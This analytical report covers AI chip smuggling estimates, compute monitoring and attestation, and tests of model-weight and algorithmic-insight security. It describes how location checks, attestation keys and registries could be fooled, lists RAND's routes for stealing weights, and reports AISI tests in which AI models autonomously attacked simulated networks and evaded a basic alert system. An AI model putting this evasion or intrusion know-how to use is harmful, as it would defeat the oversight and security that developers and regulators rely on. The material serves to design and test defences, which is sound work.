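Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Their model covers the same two routes that Grunewald and Aird described in 2023, through shell companies and cloud fronts. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used that figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025. The table uses Epoch's recalculation of both estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

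| Year and unit | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

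For 2025, Epoch's estimate is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54% higher in computing power, because Epoch assumes more of the chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips of 2024 as 140,000 H100-equivalents, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s. Using Epoch's conversion would reduce ChinaTalk's two-year total from 452,000 H100-equivalents to about 415,000.

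A single new case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro indictment. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would obtain more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for 2024 was 11 times as high, mainly because journalists had since reported much larger deals.

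Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces in late 2024 and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for each server listing and 400 for each card listing:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

This is close to the estimate for the year, but it measures stock at one time rather than annual sales. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings were probably fake and that the largest sales would not appear online. Several sellers may also have advertised the same chips.

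In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher estimate, that restricted Nvidia hardware using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. The number would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts include cooling and other equipment. SemiAnalysis may also have counted chips that arrived in 2026, after Epoch's estimate ends. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* attributes an estimate of about two million chips for 2024 and 2025 to Epoch, but Epoch's April estimate was 466,000, so the larger number needs checking.

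Chinese companies may get access to more restricted chips by renting them abroad than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk estimates that they could rent about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The middle figure is more than twice its estimate for smuggling. Stopping all smuggling would not reduce this rented access.

### What trade records add

Customs records are a more independent check, because they come from shipping documents rather than from journalists or prosecutors. The exporting and importing countries both record a trade, and a large difference between their records may indicate smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises such a comparison from September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

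Smugglers could cause this gap by lying to Malaysian customs and then declaring the goods correctly in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. In October 2026, Malaysian officials found 30 AI servers falsely declared as electronic components at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. They linked the shipment to a group whose seized chips were worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, which is very roughly $25 million, or about 1% of the gap.

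The gap may also have innocent explanations. International freight and insurance, which import figures include but export figures usually leave out, could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. Routing could explain much more. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Customs categories also mix AI servers with ordinary computers, so the missing $3.2 billion need not all be controlled goods.

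If the trade gap were all smuggled AI hardware, it would represent roughly 76,000 to 94,000 chips at $34,000 to $42,000 each, about a sixth to a fifth of Epoch's estimate of 466,000 for the two years. The gap is therefore compatible with the estimate only if smugglers moved most of the chips by other routes or disguised them in both countries' records.

A stronger test would compare the number of chips Malaysia has imported with the number in its data centres plus the number it knows have left the country. Fernholz cites an Epoch estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that in November 2026 the trade ministry was asking customs whether any imported chips had been re-exported. Malaysia has required export permits for American AI chips only since July 2025, so earlier exports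 will be harder to trace. The trade minister has also asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers. Without those names, the government cannot easily check where the chips went.

### Restricted chips found in China

Chinese public records show that restricted chips arrive, but they give little indication of how many. C4ADS found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, in procurement records. Its report *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutes often bought them in large orders for many products, from regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia goods.

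Not all of these examples are evidence of recent smuggling. One state-owned institute bought four A100s, which the US has restricted since October 2022, but they may have been among the almost 200,000 that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese buyers obtained legally before then. Another example, from Shanghai Maritime University, was a tender that had not yet led to a contract.

The $13.4 million in shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia also needs careful reading. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025. If those chips are part of the total, that day accounts for about 65% of it. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so some of the journeys from Taiwan could be legitimate. Some high-value records also lacked weights or freight costs and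 gave suspiciously round values.

Physical finds can be more precise. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Its maker, Gigabyte, used serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer that had received it legally as a sample in late 2025. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 restricted B300 chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, but could not determine their physical location. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found traces of training on Blackwell chips in the weights of leading Chinese models. As Fernholz points out, the developers could have used those chips in data centres outside China.

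Investigators could also use serial numbers to estimate the detection rate instead of guessing it. If they identified a random sample of smuggled chips in China and found that 25% came from known schemes, that would be evidence of a detection rate of about 25%. The chips found so far are far too few for this and aren't a random sample.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia had earlier claimed there was no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026, responding to Lava's discovery, it argued instead that diversion was insignificant. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a spokesperson who said that recent court cases involved "less than one half of one percent" of controlled products and called this "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

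Court cases leave out undetected schemes, so they set no upper limit on smuggling. The percentage smuggled also depends on the total number of chips it is measured against. The spokesperson mentioned tens of millions of Nvidia chips in approved countries, and half of one percent of 20 million would still be 100,000 chips.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestically designed chips, twice its estimate of what smugglers brought in. Even if Nvidia is right that few of its chips are diverted, they could still make up a large share of China's computing power.

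## Testing compute monitoring: location, attestation and inspection

Estimates of smuggling vary so widely partly because nobody has a complete, up-to-date record of where AI chips are. Compute monitoring would supply one and show who is using the chips and for what. Parts of it already exist. Cloud companies keep billing records, electricity meters measure a site's power use, and recent Nvidia chips contain a secret key that can be used to verify their identity. Nvidia is now introducing location checks for some foreign customers. A worldwide chip registry and chips that enforce rules on their own use are still proposals.

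### What could work within a year

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides monitoring into checks of location, user and use. It selects ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce in about a year, although BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

| Question | Method | Already in use? | Rated effectiveness |
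|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing export documents | Partly | Low |
| Location | On-site inspection | Yes | High |
| Location | Fixed cameras | Partly | Medium |
| Location | Video tour directed by an auditor | Partly | Medium |
| Location | Random requests to send in a chip | No | High |
| Location | Signal delay | No | High |
| User | Stricter customer checks | Yes | Medium |
| User | Audits of customer checks | Partly | Medium |
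| Use | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Partly | Low |
| Use | Audits of the computing power supplied | No | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgement, not test results. "High" means that even a well-funded group backed by a state would find the method difficult to evade, which seems generous for some methods. For example, owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send a requested chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring a chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, but someone could still bring the chip back before handing it over. Requesting many chips at once would make this harder.

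All three high ratings are for location checks, which cannot detect remote access. A regime that limits remote access therefore also needs the weaker checks on who is using the compute and what they are using it for.

Auditors can estimate how much computation a customer has performed by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of chips, the time and the share of peak speed achieved. A customer who runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed performs about 10^24 operations. If the auditor assumes 40% but the customer achieves 60%, the true total is 1.5 times the estimate. A customer can also divide the work among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an older language model, could in theory have been hidden by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information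 about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds allows at most 5 milliseconds each way:

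200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,000 km

If the landmark is in Singapore, this result rules out mainland China. It can't distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Jakarta, since both are within 1,000 km. A landmark in Taipei, less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, could rule out the mainland only if the reply arrived in under 2 milliseconds. Each millisecond the chip spends preparing its reply adds 100 km to the limit.

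*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a machine's operator can always delay its replies, so a slow reply does not show that a chip is outside a forbidden region. The paper's method identifies rented chips by their physical characteristics instead of a manufacturer's key. It located one chip to within 79 km where landmarks were close together, but another, farther from its nearest landmark, only to within 298 km.

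The distance inferred from a fast reply also depends on how the signal travels. A radio link would extend the 1,000 km limit to about 1,500 km, because radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km per second. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and other fast links could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This is a particular danger if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet delays, because a faster route then makes a distant chip look close. Anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements directly.

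Even a correct location measurement does not show who is using the chip or what it is running. The method also depends on nobody having copied the chip's key to another machine. It cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse, where many diversions begin, because a chip must be switched on and connected to reply.

The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald put it at under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Ansari, citing the same earlier study, gives less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. The difference matters little to a large chipmaker, but a regulator running its own landmarks would need to know which figure is right.

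### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for customers to monitor their chips. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the results will support Commerce Department audits, and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips Epoch AI has counted worldwide, although Epoch's total includes other makers' chips.

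Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A smuggler has no reason to install it. At Megaspeed, only a comparison with Nvidia's sales records would have revealed the chips missing from the inspectors' count. The tool would be much more useful if someone other than the customer routinely compared its data with those records.

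The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips and oblige chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. On 11 November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) said the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it. Two days later, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) said it was still being considered for inclusion. Congress had not passed it by 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on the negotiations.

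The Act's effect would depend on which checks the Commerce Department accepted. Newsroom America says the draft allows facility inspections, company declarations or signals from the chip. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* adds that the version the committee passed does not require companies to install tracking technology, that existing business practices can count, and that the Commerce Secretary can waive some requirements. If a company's declaration were enough, a false declaration could defeat the check, much as false end-user documents allegedly did at Super Micro.

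In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, questioned whether tracking would work, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, which is better evidence of feasibility than a private conversation. But "untested" is still fair, because a prototype that works with a cooperative owner does not show that the method would work against a smuggler.

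### From a key in the chip to a signed report

A location check relies on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about itself. Ansari describes how this works on the H100. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries a valid signature. The chip then produces a signed report, which a protected area of the server's main processor checks. The verifier should include a fresh random number in each request so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

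| Step | Who must be trustworthy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the key in the chip | The designer and the factory | Someone keeps a copy and makes another machine pose as the chip |
| Checking the firmware | Whoever holds the key that signs it | A thief signs firmware that gives false reports |
| Signing the report | The designer, and the owner who holds the chip | A design flaw or physical attack exposes the key |
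| Checking the report | The operator of the checking system, and the manufacturer that vouches for the key | The system accepts a stolen or cancelled key |
| Matching the chip to a site and owner | Whoever keeps the registry | The entry is false or out of date |

Researchers have defeated some trusted hardware that they physically possessed. This matters more for compute monitoring than for the cloud services that attestation was designed to protect. A cloud customer uses attestation to check a remote machine, while a regulator uses it to check the machine's owner, who may have a reason to cheat and can work on the chip in private for years. A valid report is therefore strong evidence that someone with only network access has not faked it, but much weaker evidence that the owner has not.

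Ansari concludes that the goal should be hardware on which tampering leaves evidence, since no chip can resist every attack. Even a government would find it impractical to take apart and alter thousands of chips one by one. If an owner has altered a tenth of its chips, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one altered chip.

Sampling would not help if one attack worked on every chip at once. A stolen firmware key could allow such an attack, as could a flaw introduced during design or manufacturing.

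### Whether control features create new weaknesses

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches or hidden access routes into chips would create a single point of failure, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that had built-in government access and in which researchers found flaws. He did not object to optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence goes beyond that position, although the tool reports on chips and does not switch them off.

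One reply is that location checks don't need a kill switch. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would help the government locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the location software's connection to the rest of the chip to reduce the damage from a flaw.

Other researchers acknowledge the danger and try to design around it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, require that the design have no backdoors and want outsiders to be able to verify this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would publish the whole design. They would also separate the mechanism that destroys a chip's secrets after tampering from the programmable parts, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Publishing a design lets more people look for flaws, but it doesn't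 prove that the factory followed the design.

Reber's argument is strongest against licences that a chip needs in order to run. Foster plans to propose such a system in 2027. Someone could steal the licensing key, and a failure of the licensing service could stop honest customers' machines. Ansari adds that many countries would refuse to give one government the power to disable their chips, and that nobody has worked out in detail how several governments could share that power.

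The argument is weaker against location checks. Chip manufacturers can already change how a chip behaves by signing new firmware, so a stolen signing key is dangerous whether or not the chip reports its location. Location checks would still add code that could contain bugs, and they would create a record of where valuable chips are, which thieves might want.

### Which layers share a dependency

Proposals for international AI agreements usually include several layers of checks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six: one built into the chips, two that use separate monitoring devices (such as network taps and electrical sensors), and three that rely on people, including whistleblowers. The table applies three questions to these layers and to other methods.

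| Check | Same chip vendor? | Same key? | Same registry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Yes | Yes, if one manufacturer vouches for all the chips | Yes, to know which chips should report |
| Separate monitoring devices | Not if another company makes them | Not if they have their own keys | Yes, to know whether any chips lack a device |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | No | No | No, though it helps to check what people say |
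| Signal delay | Yes | Yes | Yes, to know the declared site |
| On-site inspection | Only if inspectors rely on signed reports | Only if inspectors rely on signed reports | Yes, to know which chips should be there |

The registry is the most common dependency. Koopmanschap and Barten found a registry of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals they compared, but on-chip checks in only four. Ansari describes a chip registry in the eighth proposal. A false entry could mislead several layers at once. Any registry would also start with gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

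Improving one layer can make it less independent of the others. Serial numbers can be forged, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors confirm a chip's identity with a signed report. This would catch a dummy server, but the inspection would then rely on the same key as the signal-delay check. Inspectors could keep some independence by opening a few machines and examining the hardware.

The order of the checks also matters. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal delay continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Suppose each method misses 20% of violations, independently of the other. If both checked every site, they would miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If inspectors visited only after an alarm, the system would catch 64% of violations (0.8 × 0.8) and miss 36%. Targeted visits save money, but some inspections have to be random, because otherwise anyone who deceives the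 signal-delay check will never be inspected.

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which rely on a "guarantee processor", the sealed component that Ansari considers a single point of failure. The processor could count computations and enforce rules, such as a limit on training. It might also require a firmware update every three months and block the chip until the owner installed it. Every chip would then depend on the update system. Requiring several governments to approve each update would stop any one of them from changing the rules alone, unless a single contractor stored all their keys. Every party would also have to trust the supply chain for the enclosures and processors.

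Such hardware is years away. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add it to their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between about mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding separate hardware to existing chips would be faster, but that hardware might be easier for an attacker to detach. Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms reaches a similar conclusion about timing. Of the methods for verifying claims about computing, it rates only physical inspection as ready now.

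### Trial inspections and planted discrepancies

Nuclear arms control has a precedent for rehearsing inspections before a treaty is signed. In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began studying how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how it was built. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and a British team played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's plutonium, and the inspectors used seals and radiation measurements to track it through the simulated dismantlement. The countries swapped roles in a second exercise in Britain in 2010.

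The two countries also developed an "information barrier", a device that measured an object's radiation but displayed only whether the object had passed. The hosts needed to know that the device would not reveal secrets, and the inspectors needed to know that the hosts had not rigged it, so specialists from both countries designed it together. Monitoring devices for AI chips raise the same problem, because a developer will not want inspectors to copy its model and inspectors will not trust a device that the developer built alone.

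A trial inspection of AI chips could take place in a working data centre with the owner's consent. Before the inspectors arrive, the organisers would plant discrepancies, each chosen to defeat at least one check, and keep a sealed list of them.

| Planted discrepancy | Check that should find it | Check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 registered chips moved to a building 5 km away | Comparing serial numbers at the site | Signal delay |
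| A dummy server with a genuine label | Switching it on and requesting a signed report | Reading labels |
| 20 working chips missing from the registry | Counting everything on the site | Random requests for registered chips |
| A front company renting chips for a prohibited customer | Customer checks | Every location check |

Location checks need a separate trial. The organisers could install chips at secret sites inside and outside a permitted area and let a red team try to make the outside ones pass. They should also record how often the system fails to verify a chip that is inside the area. A 1% failure rate across a million chips would leave 10,000 to explain, far more than BIS could visit.

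Checks on how compute is used need to be tested against people who are trying to hide their work. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training in cloud systems with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody was trying to disguise the training. A trial could pay one team to disguise a training run as weather modelling and ask another to find it among real scientific jobs.

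To test whether layers are independent, the organisers could disable one shared part at a time. They might tell the inspectors to ignore every report signed with the manufacturer's key, then repeat the inspection with new discrepancies of similar difficulty. In another run, they could alter the registry. If the inspectors find eight of ten discrepancies with the key and only one without it, most of their apparent layers depend on that key.

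## Testing the protection of model weights

Counting chips can reveal that one is missing, but a similar count can't reveal a theft of model weights, because the thief copies them and leaves the original in place. A test of weight security therefore has to examine who can read the weights and what data leaves the developer's systems.

The developer cannot recall a stolen copy or supervise its use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that misused its Claude models, including in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could see the misuse partly because Claude runs on systems it oversees. It could not monitor a copy on a thief's hardware, and the thief could remove the model's safety training. Using the copy would also be cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND,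 2024) cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent for producing about 750 words with such a model.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's report is the usual starting point for testing weight security. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and lists 38 ways attackers could get the weights, grouped into nine categories. RAND found evidence that real attackers had used most of these methods.

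| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Imitating a model by training another on its answers |
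| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a vendor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money they have, and matches each class to a security level. The higher levels require several independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

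| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate size of the attack | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but more access | 2 |
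| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 8 |

In 2024 RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts used their judgement to score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND combined their views into a rough consensus instead of calculating an average. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't reach them. A high score therefore doesn't show that theft from a well-protected developer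 is likely.

The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, partly because most state operations never become public.

### Turning the framework into a test plan

A developer first chooses the attacker it wants to stop, then lists the routes open to that attacker. RAND treats a route as feasible if its score is above 1, and a tester can use the same cut-off. Eight of the 38 routes are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a company that tests itself only against criminals may never try them.

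The tester then looks for a safeguard or system that many of the routes depend on. In this invented example, the attacker is a criminal group or a dishonest employee.

| Route | Main safeguards | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Physical security key; second person's approval | The permissions system |
| Bribed researcher | Second person's approval; download limits | The permissions system |
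| Extra copy on a research cluster | Access limits; searches for stray copies | The permissions system; a complete list of clusters |
| Compromised software supplier | Code review; blocked outgoing connections | The reviewers; the network team |

Three of the four routes depend on the permissions system, so the test should concentrate on the people who administer it. The organisers can put a decoy file of the same size beside the real weights and give a red team an ordinary researcher's account. They record whether the team reaches the decoy, whether it gets the file out and when the defenders notice. In a second run, they give the team an administrator's account. If only the block on outgoing connections stops the team, the developer has one working layer against a corrupt administrator instead of the two that SL3 requires.

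The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a similar test on a separate copy of its own research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used AI models to attack the copy, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model chained five steps to reach other users' work and data, for under £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route.

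A basic alert system flagged none of the models' autonomous activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. AISI also had models search the source code for flaws. That was the easiest method to start, but it took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to sort the serious flaws from the false alarms. The exercise did not target model weights, but a developer could use the same starting point to find out what one researcher's account can reach.

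### People with access

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought that a developer must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access to the weights. In a hypothetical example where each person has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people does so is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 20 people, it is 2%.

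A developer can also require two people to approve sensitive actions, and let researchers use the weights only through software that prevents copying. Both measures slow research, because a researcher may have to wait for a colleague's approval, and an experiment that needs direct access to the weights may first require new software. To test the approval rule, the organisers can have one authorised employee ask another to approve a plausible but improper request.

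In the best-known court case about an insider at an AI developer, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software, not model weights. He had copied the confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The case shows that an employee with ordinary access can take valuable material for months, but model weights should be harder to remove unnoticed because the files are much larger.

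### Copies outside the main store

A developer may need copies of its weights for training, research, internal use and public services, and customers may run the model on their own machines. RAND points out that a thief needs to steal only the least secure copy.

RAND mentions two leaks of leading models, and both involved copies that the developers had given to others. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Better security at the developers' own data centres would not have prevented either leak, because neither required a break-in there.

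The main safeguard is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored systems. Researchers then have to share those systems, and may wait for a machine when they could have used a copy on their own cluster. The organisers can test this safeguard by hiding decoy copies where researchers might leave real ones and counting how many the security team finds. A search that relies on the company's list of approved storage will miss copies on unlisted clusters.

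### Suppliers and outside testers

Developers rely on other companies for cloud services, software and equipment, so a flaw in a widely used product can expose several developers at once. RAND's remedies become stricter at each level, from a review of suppliers' security at SL2 to a rule at SL5 that allows only hardware and software made by the developer or an extremely reliable source. The SL5 rule would slow research considerably, because AI researchers rely on a large body of free software written by strangers.

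Outside evaluators are also suppliers. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) describes two incidents at METR, a non-profit that tests leading models. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice immediately because its normal use was high and the key had no spending limit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems to try to gain access to frontier models.

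The stolen key let the attackers use models but did not give them any weights. The case still shows that an evaluator's systems can be a route to a developer's models. Three developers had also been using the same contractor for their hacking tests when a misconfiguration let models reach the internet. A developer can test this dependence by assuming that an attacker controls one supplier's accounts and tracing everything those accounts can open. If those accounts can open the weight store, the supplier is a single point of failure.

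### Software that has to read the weights

Encryption protects weights in storage, but the software that runs the model normally has to decrypt them first. Anyone who controls that software may be able to copy the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the software small and reviewing every change, but engineers often change it to make the model faster or cheaper to run, and reviews delay those improvements.

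RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data isolated and encrypted in memory during use. Attestation can confirm which software is running before the decryption key is released. RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024. It would protect the weights from many people with access to the server, but a flaw in the approved software could still expose the weights.

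The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the system. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, or 16 million megabits, and the limit is 10 megabits a second:

16,000,000 / 10 = 1,600,000 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

Limiting the rate of outbound data gives defenders time to notice a theft. But a service that sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs an allowance of about 32 megabits a second. A thief who could use all of it would need less than six days to copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would disrupt legitimate work.

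Limiting file transfers does little to prevent imitation, because a rival can send a model many questions through its public service and train another model on the answers without access to the stored weights. The resulting model may be worse than the original.

### Secrets small enough to say aloud

A developer can keep its weights safe and still lose the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

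Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes in the same nine categories, and five security levels for insights. Six of the routes are new, including persuading people to reveal information in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and obtaining secrets from former employees. A set of weights may fill terabytes, but a valuable technique may take only a few sentences to explain, so limits on data transfers would not stop an employee from describing it to someone.

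A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to train a model with a stolen technique. Chip export controls therefore offer more protection after a theft of techniques than after a theft of weights. However, a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

The main safeguard is to divide the research so that few people know all of it. At the lower levels, sensitive work is shared only with the teams that need it. The highest level rules out remote work on protected insights and calls for travel restrictions and even on-site living quarters. These measures would greatly burden researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

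Internal AI tools can undermine the separation of information between teams. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. To test for this, the organisers can put a harmless, made-up secret in one team's files and ask the assistant about it from another team's account.

### AI-assisted attackers

RAND defined its attackers in 2024, when a complicated intrusion still required skilled people. AISI has since measured how much of this work AI models can do alone. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its tests on simulated company networks with no active defences. In one test, "The Last Ones", a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

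AISI then built a harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
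|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

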